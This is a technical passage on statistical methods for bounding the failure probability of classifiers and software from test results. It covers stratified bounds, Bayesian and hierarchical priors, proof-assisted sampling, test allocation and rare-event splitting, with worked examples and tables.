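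In their worked example, 3,000 tests with no failures cover five classes of input, and only six of the tests fall in the rarest class. When the classes appear in the same proportions in testing as in use, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0010. If the rarest class then grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, and the most common class shrinks by the same amount, the exact bound rises to 0.040, forty times as high. Ehrenberger's formula, which multiplies by the square of the weight, gives only 0.0021 for the same case.

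The simple formula gives 0.051 here instead of 0.040 because replacing 1 − p with e^(−p) is a rough approximation when a cell has only six tests. With fewer than three tests, the formula could even put a cell's failure rate above 1. For cells with so few tests, Bishop and Povyakalo assume that the worst cell always fails, subtract its expected test failures from the permitted 3.0, and move on to the next-worst cell. A cell without tests has no expected test failures to subtract, so its whole weight goes into the bound. This matters when the cells are very small. If cells containing 1% of use have no tests, the bound can't be below 0.01, however well the other tests went.

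An assessor who expects the profile to change can add tests in advance. If 300 more tests of the rarest class pass, the bound after the change is 0.0022 instead of 0.040. With 300 extra tests in every class, which increases the original total by half, the bound stays at 0.0010 for any profile in which no class gains more than ten percentage points. Fewer extra tests are enough if only the frequencies of very rare classes are uncertain. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, running at least five tests in each of 50 such classes takes at most 250 extra tests, on top of the 4,600 needed for a bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence.

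All of this assumes that every test passes and that the failure rates within each class stay the same.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, later used the same reasoning for systems whose components have each been tested separately without failure. They do not assume that the components fail independently. In the worst case, all the failure probability again falls on a single set of components. Of the sets whose joint failure would bring down the system, it is the one with the fewest tests in total.

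### The gamma method for a few failures

Public-health statisticians face a similar problem when they compare cancer death rates between regions. To adjust for age, they sum the age groups' death rates using standard weights, and some groups may have no deaths. In 1997, Fay and Feuer published a bound for such sums that can be computed without a search.

It starts from the exact bound for a single rare count. If x failures follow a Poisson distribution, which is close to the binomial when failures are rare, the upper bound for the expected number is a quantile of a gamma distribution with mean x + 1 and variance x + 1. The added 1 stands for one more failure that the tests might have found. For a weighted sum, Fay and Feuer use a gamma distribution with

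mean = P̂ + u_max

variance = Σ u_i² x_i + u_max²

where u_i is again w_i/n_i and u_max is the largest of these values. In other words, they add one imaginary failure in the cell where it would count most. The upper bound is the 1 − α quantile of this distribution.

For the traffic-light reader, the imaginary failure is a daylight failure and adds 0.0009. The mean becomes 0.00175, the standard deviation 0.00092, and the 95% bound 0.0035. This bound is very close to the Buehler bound of 0.0034 and takes one line of code to compute. The gamma bound covers P in at least 95% of campaigns at all five daylight failure rates where the normal bound covered it in 59% to 89%.

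With no failures, the gamma distribution has mean and standard deviation u_max, and its quantile is ln(1/α) × u_max, the same as the bound derived above. If all the u_i are equal, the method gives the exact Poisson bound for the total number of failures. There is no general proof of its coverage when the u_i differ, but Fay and Feuer found it conservative in their simulations. Adding a single imaginary failure also avoids the upward bias caused by adding pseudo-counts to every cell.

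### Bounds that use only the range of the data

Another family of bounds comes from concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average can stray from its true value whatever the shape of the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the terms be independent and lie within known limits. For a weighted sum of cell failure rates it gives

U = P̂ + √(½ ln(1/α) Σ w_i²/n_i)

The formula holds for any number of tests, but it is loose when failures are rare because it allows for the largest variance a pass-or-fail test can have, which occurs at a failure rate of one half. For the traffic-light reader, the bound is 0.036, ten times the gamma bound. With tests drawn from the operational profile, a margin of 0.001 would require about 1.5 million tests, whereas the exact bound requires only 3,000 tests with no failures.

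Empirical Bernstein bounds improve on this by estimating the variance from the data and adding a term for the error in that estimate. In a version by Maurer and Pontil (2009), the extra term for n tests is 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)). After 3,000 tests without a failure, the estimated variance is zero, so the 95% bound equals the extra term, 0.0029. That is about three times the exact bound, but it shrinks as 1/n, while Hoeffding's margin shrinks only as 1/√n.

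The table compares the methods at 95% confidence for the traffic-light reader and for the 100 equal cells with 100 clean tests each.

| Method | Traffic-light reader | 100 clean cells |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Buehler, ranked by the estimate | 0.0034 | 0.0003 |
| Gamma | 0.0035 | 0.0003 |
| Bonferroni sum of exact bounds | 0.0053 | 0.073 |
| Fisher's combination | 0.0061 | 0.012 |
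| Hoeffding | 0.036 | 0.012 |

Concentration inequalities are more useful when the scores are not simply pass or fail, or when the number of tests depends on the results.

### Stopping when the results look good

The bounds so far assume that the number of tests is fixed in advance. Suppose instead that a tester adds tests after each failure, aiming to claim a failure probability of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. About 3,000 tests are enough if none fails. If one fails, the tester continues to a total of about 4,740, where the exact bound for one failure drops to 0.001. After a second failure the total rises to about 6,290, and after a third to about 7,750.

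Each of these bounds is correct for its own number of tests, but the tester gets several chances to make the claim. If the true rate is just above 0.001, the tester makes a false claim at the first stopping point in 5% of campaigns. Allowing one failure raises this to 7.6%, and allowing three raises it to 10.8%. A tester with no limit on the number of tests would almost always eventually make a false claim.

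A related problem arises when developers correct the software after each failure and start a new test campaign. If five successive versions all have a true failure rate just above 0.001, and each gets one new campaign of 3,000 tests, there is a 23% chance that at least one version completes its campaign without a failure.

One remedy for the single campaign is to fix the number of tests beforehand. Another is to use a confidence sequence, which gives a bound for each number of tests such that all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The tester can then look at the results after every test and stop at any time.

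Betting provides a simple way to build an upper bound on the failure rate. To check whether the rate could be p or higher, the tester imagines a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets on each test that the classifier will pass. The odds are fair if the failure rate is exactly p, so if it is p or higher, the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's theorem, the gambler's money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. If it reaches 20, the tester rules out p and every higher rate.

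The result depends on how much the gambler stakes. Staking everything each time gives the exact bound of about 3/n while all tests pass, but one failure takes all the money and no later test can improve the bound. If the gambler stakes half, a failure only halves the money. After x failures in n tests, the bound is then approximately

U = 2(ln 20 + x ln 2)/n

With no failures, this bound is 6/n, twice the exact bound. For the night cell, with five failures in 1,000 tests, it is 0.013, while the exact bound is 0.0105. Better strategies adjust the stake to the failures seen so far. Being allowed to stop testing at any time therefore usually makes the bound moderately higher.

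### Independent priors add up

A uniform prior on each of the traffic-light reader's three cells gives a 95% credible bound of 0.0037 for P, close to the gamma and Buehler bounds. With many cells, the same priors give a very different result.

In the example of 100 clean cells, each cell has a posterior mean failure rate of 1/102 after 100 passes, and so does P, at about 1%. If the assessor had treated all 10,000 tests as one sample with a single uniform prior, the posterior mean of P would have been 1/10,002, or about 0.01%. The 95% credible upper bound on P is 1.15% with separate cells and 0.03% with one pooled sample.

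The posterior from the separate priors is also far too overconfident. It gives a 95% probability that P is above 0.8%, although none of the 10,000 tests failed. If the true rate were 0.8%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 10^35.

This happens because the separate priors together imply a strong belief about the whole classifier. A uniform prior for one cell gives almost no information about that cell's failure rate, but the average of 100 independent uniform variables is nearly always close to one half. So before any testing, the assessor is 95% sure that the classifier fails on between 44% and 56% of inputs. No one would state such a belief directly, and 100 tests per cell are not enough to overcome it.

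The effect appears even with five cells. In the hypothetical web service of Pietrantuono and colleagues, the uniform priors added the equivalent of five failures to the five that occurred, which doubled the estimate.

The assessor could weaken each prior by giving it only 1/m of an imaginary failure. The posterior mean for the 100 cells would then return to about 0.01%. But this still treats the cells as unrelated, so finding no failures in 99 of them would not change the estimate for the hundredth.

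### Shared priors and sets of priors

With a hierarchical prior, test results from one cell also affect the estimates for other cells. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use such a prior in HIP-LLM, their method for language models. Within a domain such as coding, they assume that the subdomains' success probabilities come from a common Beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν. The strength acts like a count of earlier tests, and the larger it is, the closer together the success probabilities are expected to lie. The assessor doesn't know μ or ν, so μ has a Beta(a, b) prior and ν has a Gamma(c, d) prior. Results in one subdomain update the distributions of μ and ν, which in turn changes the estimates for the other subdomains. The method treats different domains as independent.

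Such a prior solves the problem of separate priors for the 100 clean cells. With a uniform prior on μ and ν fixed at 1, the posterior mean of P is about 0.002%. It rises to about 0.007% at ν = 100 and approaches the pooled figure of 0.01% as ν grows further. One hundred clean cells are strong evidence that failures are rare in this kind of cell, and the shared prior applies that evidence to each one. But if the cells are not alike, a shared prior could make a rarely tested fog cell look safe because many daylight cells are.

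Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues form their set of priors by letting a, b, c and d vary within ranges. In their example, an assessor believes that a model's success probability lies between 0.8 and 0.9, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. They translate this into a between 8 and 18, b between 2 and 4, c between 3 and 10, and d = 0.1. These ranges also allow means below 0.8, such as 0.67 when a = 8 and b = 4.

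With no failures, the result can depend mostly on the range chosen for the prior's parameters. In their experiments, b, which acts like a number of imaginary failures at the top level, ranged from 1 to 12. For the 100 clean cells, raising b from 1 to 12 would raise the posterior mean of P about twelvefold. Such a range shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior, but the assessor can't tell from it which end to believe.

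Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four language models on two coding and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other. Raising the harder benchmark's weight from 0.10 to 0.90 would lower GPT-4o's weighted average from 87% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same shift would change its average by only about five percentage points. Uncertainty about how people use a model can thus matter more than the choice of prior.

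They also compared the methods on simulated data with a true success probability of 0.586. The four subdomains had 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 tests. These are the results with the correct weights:

| Method | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform priors | 0.578 | 0.549 to 0.606 |
| Independent informative priors | 0.580 | 0.554 to 0.604 |
| One shared hierarchical prior (HiBayES) | 0.575 | 0.546 to 0.601 |
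| Set of shared priors (HIP-LLM) | 0.574 to 0.582 | 0.545 to 0.610 |

All four intervals contain the true value. HIP-LLM's is the widest, as expected if it allows for more uncertainty. The informative priors did slightly better partly because they were centred on the true values, which a real assessor would not know. The simulated model failed on about 41% of tasks, so the experiment does not test rare failures. Four uniform priors together add only four imaginary failures to several hundred real ones, so they have almost no effect here. The comparison also reports only one interval per method, not how often each method's interval would contain the true value over many simulated campaigns.

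### Proving some cells safe

With sampling alone, a tester needs about 3/P tests without a failure to get an upper bound of P on the failure probability, however the tester divides the inputs. Proofs can reduce this number, because a cell in which the program provably never fails adds nothing to the total failure probability. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents DiSE, a tool that combines proofs with sampling.

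DiSE forms its cells from the program's branches. For example, if a program handles inputs below 50 differently from the rest, the tool can split the inputs at 50. It then uses an automatic solver to check whether all inputs in a cell follow the same path and either all pass or all fail. If the solver proves this, the cell's failure rate is exactly 0 or 1 and needs no sampling. Otherwise the tool can split the cell further or draw samples from it. At each step it chooses the action expected to reduce error the most for the computation it takes.

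Ray and Thakkar prove that, with the chosen confidence, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

Σ w_i h_i (sampled cells) + Σ w_i (cells not yet examined) + β

Here h_i is the margin of error for cell i, and β allows for errors in the weights. Cells that the solver has settled contribute nothing, and untested, unproved cells contribute their full weight. Sampling shrinks the first sum, and proofs can remove a cell from either sum.

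DiSE uses earlier results to decide where to sample, so an ordinary fixed-sample interval would not be valid. Instead, it uses a confidence sequence by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that adapts to the observed variance. It also divides the permitted error by the largest number of cells it may create, which is again the Bonferroni correction. The first sum can therefore be far too cautious if many cells remain open, as it was for the 100 clean cells. The method works best when proofs settle nearly everything and only a few cells need sampling.

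In Ray and Thakkar's introductory example, a safety monitor can fail only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the usage profile. One solver query proves that it cannot fail on the other 99.43%. Sampling only inputs of 50 or more then yields about 175 times as many relevant tests as sampling from the whole profile.

For a larger evaluation, they started from 601 programs in a public collection for software-verification contests. They excluded 475 because, for example, the programs used unsupported operations, had no variable input or ran too long. The collection has no usage data, so they assumed a profile in which small numbers are much more common than large ones. These are the results for the remaining 126 programs:

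| Method | Programs with an exact result | Median margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Proofs only | 51 | 0.043 |
| DiSE | 59 | 0.0030 |

DiSE had a smaller margin than the proofs-only method on 50 programs, the same margin on 71 and a larger one on 5. Its margin was smaller than sampling's on 64 programs and larger on 62, and its median margin was six times as large as sampling's. The sampling method used Wilson's interval, which assumes a fixed number of tests and does not guarantee its coverage, so the comparison favours sampling. Sampling's reported median margin is also hard to reconcile with the stated budget of 2,000 runs, because even if every run passes, Wilson's 95% interval has a margin of almost 0.001, twice that median.

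The advantage was clearer for rare events concentrated in a few regions. In one experiment, about 0.7% of inputs exceeded a load limit, and the task was to decide whether the true share was above or below a given threshold. DiSE needed about 520 samples even when the threshold was extremely close to the true share. When the threshold was within 0.0005 of the true share, plain sampling reached no decision within 200,000 samples. For events with a probability above about 1%, plain sampling took less computation because it did not run the solver.

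Ray and Thakkar also calculate how many runs are needed to show that a failure probability is at most one in a billion. With sampling alone and no failures, 95% confidence requires 3/10⁻⁹, or three billion runs. If a proof rules out failures everywhere except in a region of weight w, the tests need to show only that the failure rate within that region is at most 10⁻⁹/w, which takes 3w/10⁻⁹ runs there without a failure. That is three million runs if w is one in a thousand, and 3,000 if w is one in a million. Confidence sequences and the correction for several cells would increase these numbers somewhat.

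The calculation assumes that the weight w is known exactly. If w were wrong by a factor of ten, the bound would be too, and an assessor can hardly measure a weight of one in a million from a few thousand records of use. Obtaining the proof is also an obstacle for neural classifiers, because DiSE supports only programs with integer arithmetic. The assessor would need a different verifier that could prove correct behaviour for nearly all the inputs the network meets in use.

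## Choosing which cells to sample and how often

Testers have to test every cell they cannot prove safe, and the number of tests they can run is limited. The best way to divide the tests among cells depends on the aim, because the division that gives the most precise estimate of P can leave the upper bound on P almost unchanged.

### Neyman's allocation

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the allocation that minimises the variance of a weighted sum. With known weights, that variance is Σ w_i² s_i²/n_i, where s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)) is the standard deviation of a single test in cell i. One more test in the cell lowers the variance by about w_i² s_i²/n_i². If this saving were larger at night than in fog, the testers could gain by moving a test from fog to night. At the best division the saving is therefore equal in all cells, so w_i s_i/n_i is equal too, and

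n_i = n × w_i s_i / Σ w_j s_j

The variance is then (Σ w_i s_i)²/n. When failures are rare, s_i is close to √p_i, so a cell with 100 times the failure rate gets ten times as many tests per unit of weight. If tests differ in cost, the testers divide each cell's share by the square root of its cost per test. For example, if fog images cost four times as much as other images, the fog cell gets half as many tests, relative to the other cells, as it would if all images cost the same.

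Neyman's formula requires the true failure rates, but the testers have only estimates. Suppose they can run 3,000 more tests of the traffic-light reader and allocate them using the failure rates estimated from the first 3,000. No daylight image failed, so the estimated s for daylight is 0. The formula assigns 2,292 tests to night, 708 to fog and none to daylight. But daylight failures could still add 0.0027 to P, which is three times the current estimate of P.

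If the new night and fog images failed at the same rates as before, the gamma bound would stay at about 0.0035. If the testers ran all 3,000 tests on daylight images instead and every image passed, the bound would fall to 0.0016.

A simple precaution is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each cell when planning the tests, but not when estimating P. The failure rate used for planning then becomes about 0.001 for daylight, and daylight gets about three quarters of the new tests.

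### Allocating tests for a low bound

When every test passes, the upper bound is about 3.0 times the largest ratio w_i/n_i, as derived in the previous section. The best allocation makes all these ratios equal, so n_i is proportional to w_i. Neyman's formula gives the same allocation if all cells have the same failure rate.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) uses a different rule for autonomous vehicles. It minimises Σ w_i/(n_i + 2), where 1/(n_i + 2) is the posterior mean failure rate after n_i passes under a uniform prior. By the same reasoning as for Neyman's formula, the minimum occurs when n_i + 2 is proportional to √w_i. Rare cells get more tests than under proportional allocation because each cell has its own prior, and it takes tests in that cell to overcome it.

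The table shows how each rule divides 3,000 tests of the reader among the cells, and the resulting 95% upper bound if all the tests pass and there are no earlier results.

| Rule | Daylight | Night | Fog | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0027 |
| Neyman, estimated rates | 0 | 2,292 | 708 | 0.90 |
| Neyman, daylight rate of 0.001 | 2,322 | 518 | 160 | 0.0012 |
| Square root of weight | 2,112 | 667 | 221 | 0.0013 |
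| Proportional to weight | 2,700 | 270 | 30 | 0.0010 |

The square-root rule does better than the proportional rule by the measure Haensel and colleagues use, with a posterior mean for P of 0.0006 instead of 0.0010. But this mean depends on the priors, and a safety claim requires a bound on P rather than an average.

Their method also multiplies each cell's term by the severity of an accident there, which shifts tests towards dangerous situations. They update the weights by counting the situations that the deployed fleet encounters. When the vehicles move to a new city, the manufacturer can add tests until the estimated risk is back below a limit, run a fixed number of tests in the cells where they reduce that estimate most, or do both.

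### Letting the results guide the tests

Instead of fixing the allocation beforehand, testers can choose each cell in the light of the results so far. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, describe two such methods. Gradient-based sampling gives the next test to the cell with the largest value of

w_i² V̂_i/(n_i + 1)²

where V̂_i is the estimated variance of a single test. This is roughly the saving that Neyman's argument equalises. In the traffic-light example, the next 2,240 or so tests would all go to night if its estimated rate did not change, and later ones would alternate between night and fog. Daylight, with an estimated variance of 0, would never get another test.

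This also biases the estimate of P. Suppose the true daylight rate is 0.001. In 37% of campaigns, the first 1,000 daylight images all pass and the daylight estimate stays at 0 permanently. In the rest, daylight gets more tests, which bring any overestimate back towards 0.001. The average daylight estimate can therefore be up to 37% too low. To avoid the bias, testers can use the first batch only to choose the allocation and estimate P from a second batch that includes every cell.

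The other method, MCUCB, comes from numerical integration. It uses an upper confidence limit for each cell in place of the estimate, so a cell with few tests or no failures is still sampled. If the testers put the exact 95% bounds for the three cells into Neyman's formula, daylight gets 81% of the tests, night 15% and fog 4%, which is fairly close to the proportional allocation. With either method, the number of tests in a cell depends on earlier results, so each cell needs a confidence sequence instead of a bound for a fixed number of tests.

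### Early experiments on neural networks

Testers of neural networks usually have plenty of unlabelled inputs, but labelling them is expensive. They want to choose a few hundred to label, using a quantity that can be calculated without labels, such as the network's confidence in its answer.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, tried two ways of doing this. One sorts inputs by confidence. The other picks tests whose values in the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its answer, resemble those of the whole unlabelled collection. They report that this roughly halved the number of labels needed.

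*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method for finding many failures and estimating accuracy from the same tests. DeepEST draws the first image at random. For each later draw, with probability 0.8, it favours images that seem likely to fail given those already chosen. Otherwise, it picks an unused image at random. To correct for this preference, the estimator divides each failure by the probability with which the method chose that image.

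The comparison used five pairs of networks and image collections, with 200 tests per run and 30 runs each. One version of DeepEST used confidence to guide sampling, and another used confidence combined with distance from the training data. Relative precision is the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the method, so values above 1 mean the method had the smaller error.

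| Network and images | True error rate | Failures found, random | Failures found, confidence | Relative precision, confidence | Relative precision, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 0.0095 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 0.0132 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 0.1934 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.0641 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
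| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.2952 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The confidence version found the most failures in every case but was always less precise than random sampling. One likely reason for the lower precision is how the estimator weights failures on images that had a low predicted chance of failing. If an image has almost no chance of selection except through the random picks, its failure adds about 0.025 to the estimated error rate, which is more than twice the true rate for ConvNet5. As with the daylight cell, a single failure has a large effect on the estimate.

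With 30 runs, ratios between about 0.5 and 2 could easily be due to chance. The combined version's gains on the first three pairs and the confidence version's losses on the last two fall outside this range. Li and colleagues' hidden-layer method was more precise than random sampling on only two of the five pairs, and only one of those gains was large (a factor of 2.5 on LeNet5). The number of labels needed was not consistently halved here.

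Guerriero and colleagues also varied the number of tests from 50 to 800. With few tests, 18 of the 30 random samples for ConvNet5 contained no failures, giving an estimated accuracy of 100%. At an error rate of 0.0095, 62% of 50-test samples should contain no failures.

### The replication on language models for code

Asgari and colleagues repeated and extended these comparisons on language models that classify program code. They used 17 models, each already trained for one of three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, finding security vulnerabilities, and recognising code that its developers had marked as needing repair (technical debt). They tested 13 sampling methods with budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels, and ran each combination 30 times.

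All thirteen methods except simple random sampling needed a guide, and the study tried seven guides. Four measure how uncertain the model's answer is. The other three measure "surprise", meaning how unusual the model's internal values are compared with those for its training data.

The error measure was the root mean squared error, the typical distance between the estimated and the true accuracy. The next table gives the range, across the seven guides, of the median error over the models with 200 labels.

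| Method | Same function | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCenterHT | 0.019–0.023 | 0.021–0.030 | 0.028–0.033 |
| D²Strat | 0.020–0.024 | 0.022–0.032 | 0.031–0.034 |
| Gradient-based sampling | 0.019–0.030 | 0.024–0.035 | 0.032–0.037 |
| Simple random sampling | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| MCUCB | 0.025–0.029 | 0.038–0.044 | 0.041–0.043 |
| Neyman allocation | 0.019–0.057 | 0.022–0.074 | 0.029–0.059 |
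| DeepEST | 0.049–0.059 | 0.049–0.088 | 0.084–0.096 |
| Pivotal sampling | 0.116–0.189 | 0.222–0.260 | 0.159–0.327 |

KCenterHT and D²Strat also ranked first when Asgari and colleagues pooled all budgets, tasks and models. Both divide the inputs into cells by a single risk score, then sample at random within each cell. KCenterHT places each new cell centre as far as possible from those already chosen, so that extreme scores get their own cells. D²Strat chooses centres at random, with a higher chance for scores far from the existing centres. Pivotal sampling and RHC, another unequal-probability method, came last. Pivotal sampling sets each input's chance of selection according to its score.

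The gain over simple random sampling is modest. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so random sampling would need 10% to 50% more labels to match a typical KCenterHT result. Fogliato and colleagues saved far more labels on CIFAR-10, where the classifier's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well.

Neyman allocation was among the most accurate methods when guided by one of the surprise measures, but mostly worse than random sampling when guided by the uncertainty measures. The study does not explain the difference. A probable cause is that the formula relies on advance estimates of the variance within each cell, and a wrong estimate can leave an important cell with too few tests.

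DeepEST was again good at finding failures and poor at estimating accuracy. It found 95 failures in the vulnerability task when confidence was the guide, compared with 77 for random sampling. KCenterHT found about as many as random sampling. Computing the guides took a median of about two and a half minutes per 1,000 pieces of code, mostly to run the models, which is little time compared with what a security expert needs to label the code.

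These experiments have two drawbacks as evidence for a safety claim. They measure estimation error rather than the coverage of an upper bound, and all but one of the models were wrong on at least 24% of inputs. For the other model, which was wrong on 1%, KCenterHT guided by confidence had an estimation error of 0.005, compared with the 0.007 that the binomial formula gives for simple random sampling. That is about half the variance, but the error is still half as large as the failure rate.

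### When there are too many cells to test

All these allocations assume that the tester can sample every cell. If the cells are small regions around images, there are far more of them than anyone could sample.

One cautious answer is to test the heaviest cells and count all the others as failures. If T is the set of tested cells, then

P ≤ Σ w_i p_i (cells in T) + Σ w_i (all other cells)

With an upper bound for the first sum, this gives a valid bound on P. It works for software with a few common modes and some very rare ones, but a bound of 0.001 requires the untested cells to make up less than 0.1% of use. In Zhao and colleagues' example with 62,500 cells, no cell can have a weight above 0.000064. The 1,000 heaviest cells therefore cover at most 6.4% of use, and even if the classifier never fails in any of them, the bound cannot be lower than 0.936.

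The alternative is to draw k cells at random and let them represent the rest, as Dong and colleagues do with their image regions. In symbols, their weighted mean and its variance are:

P̂ = Σ w_i p̂_i / Σ w_i

V̂ = (Σ w_i p̂_i² / Σ w_i − P̂²)/(k − 1)

The expression in brackets is the weighted spread of the rates around their mean. If all the weights are equal, V̂ is the standard estimate of the variance of an average.

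With unequal weights, dividing by k − 1 is wrong. Suppose the rates of the regions vary independently of the weights, with variance σ². The variance of the weighted mean is then

σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)² = σ²/k_eff, where k_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size, k_eff, is the number of equally weighted regions that would give the same precision. If 10 of 100 regions have a weight of 10 and the other 90 have a weight of 1, the weights add up to 190 and their squares to 1,090, so k_eff is 190²/1,090, or about 33. Dong and colleagues' formula divides by 99 when it should divide by about 32. Its variance is therefore about a third of what it should be, and the margin that the normal bound adds to the estimate should be about 1.75 times as wide.

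Replacing k − 1 by k_eff − 1 corrects this as long as the failure rates do not depend on the weights. If they do, for instance because the heaviest regions are also the easiest, survey statisticians use

V̂ = Σ w_i² (p̂_i − P̂)² / (Σ w_i)²

which takes each region's own deviation into account. A better design avoids the problem altogether. If the assessor draws regions with probability proportional to their weight, a plain average of the rates estimates P, every region counts equally, and k − 1 is right.

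### Noise within the sampled cells

Dong and colleagues' formula needs no separate term for the sampling error of each p̂_i, even when these errors are large, as long as they are independent. Suppose 100 equally weighted regions all have a true failure rate of 0.01 and get 100 tests each. Their estimated rates have a standard deviation of about 0.01 through chance alone. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.001 for the average, which is what the binomial formula gives for 10,000 tests in a single sample. The spread of the estimated rates already includes the variance within regions, so a separate term would count it twice. However, an error common to all regions does not show up in the spread, because it moves every rate in the same direction.

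This also helps to decide how many tests each region should get. Let τ² be the variance of the true rates between regions and v the average variance of a single test within a region. With k equally weighted regions and n tests in each, the variance of the average is

τ²/k + v/(kn)

When the total number of tests, kn, is fixed, the first term falls as k grows and the second does not change. Testing many regions lightly is therefore better than testing a few thoroughly, unless each new region takes a lot of work, for example because a person has to label its central image.

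### Results for images and vehicles

Dong and colleagues applied the method to MNIST and CIFAR-10. On each dataset, they compared a normally trained network with an adversarially trained one, which had learned from images altered to cause mistakes. Each region contained every image whose pixels differed from those of a central image by at most 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

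| Images | Training | Ordinary test error | Regions | Estimate of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 0.0235 | 70,000 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0212 | 70,000 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 0.0854 | 25,000 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.1628 | 25,000 | 0.097 |

One row of the table takes about 8 hours to compute for MNIST, at the reported 0.43 seconds per region, and about 47 hours for CIFAR-10, at 6.74 seconds per region.

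Adversarial training cut the CIFAR-10 estimate by more than two thirds, although the ordinary test error nearly doubled. Much of the difference arises because Dong and colleagues assume that every image in a region is equally likely, so most of the tested images carry heavy random noise, which a camera in normal use may seldom produce. The estimate for the normally trained network mainly shows how badly it performs on such noisy images.

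The MNIST estimate is instead hard to trust because it depends mostly on the density estimate, which gives very little weight to the regions where the network fails. For the normally trained network, the unweighted average of the regions' failure rates was above the test error of 0.0235, so the weights must have lowered the estimate about fifty-fold or more. Also, 70,000 is the size of the whole MNIST collection, and the network was trained on 60,000 of those images. If the regions surround those images, the estimate largely describes inputs close to the network's training data.

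The underwater vehicle was a simulated inspection robot that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Dong and colleagues compressed each camera image into eight numbers to estimate the density. As with CIFAR-10, the weights were fairly even, so the weighted and unweighted results were similar. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, although the average precision of detection on test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85 (the maximum is 1).

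On a real ground vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, average precision fell much further, from 0.99 to 0.80, and adversarial training appeared to make the vehicle less reliable. Dong and colleagues conclude that resistance to noise does not make up for a large loss of ordinary accuracy. They did not compare the bound with an independently measured failure probability in use in either case, so the bound's coverage is unknown.

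### Very rare failures within a cell

If a classifier fails on three in ten million inputs from a region, plain sampling needs over 300 million tests to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted a method from physics that needs far fewer tests when failures are extremely rare. Dong and colleagues used this method for their image regions.

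The method, multilevel splitting, works because a network's output shows how close an input came to failing. The score of an input is the network's highest value for any wrong label minus its value for the correct one. It is negative when the network is right and reaches 0 at a failure. The method approaches 0 in stages:

1. Draw N inputs at random from the region and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the best-scoring tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
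3. Copy the surviving inputs at random until there are N again.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps. Undo any step that leaves the region or takes the score below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new inputs until the level reaches 0, and note what fraction of the inputs are failures.

Each stage before the last multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 30% of the inputs fail after six such stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in ten million. If the classifier never fails in the region, the level never reaches 0, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report 0.

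Splitting reduces the number of network runs more when failures are rarer. In their first experiment, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 small steps per stage. With these settings, six stages take about 60 million runs and, under ideal conditions, give a relative error of 7.5%. Plain sampling would need about 590 million runs for the same precision, only ten times as many. At a failure rate of three in ten trillion, to get a relative error just above 10%, splitting needs about 120 million runs and plain sampling needs about 300 trillion.

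*SCARCE* (2026) attributes the difference to the number of stages, which grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of samples needed for plain sampling grows with 1/p. The errors of the stages add up, so N must also grow to keep the relative error the same.

Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network came with 500 safety properties, and exact methods had shown that inputs could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling missed eight even with ten billion inputs, which took about three minutes per property. On image networks, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

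The copies in step 3 start identical, and a limited number of steps does not make them fully independent, so the estimate can be biased. Webb and colleagues needed more steps for larger images and rarer failures. They computed their error bars from 30 repeated runs. An assessor could estimate the variance for a region in the same way, but repeated runs would not reveal a bias that is the same in every run.

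More seriously, the scores can lead the inputs in the wrong direction. If a region contains two separate groups of failures, all the surviving copies may end up near one of them. Engineers call this staged method subset simulation. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) choose the levels so that inputs survive in several directions at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the stages with importance sampling, which draws inputs from a deliberately shifted distribution and weights them to correct for the shift.

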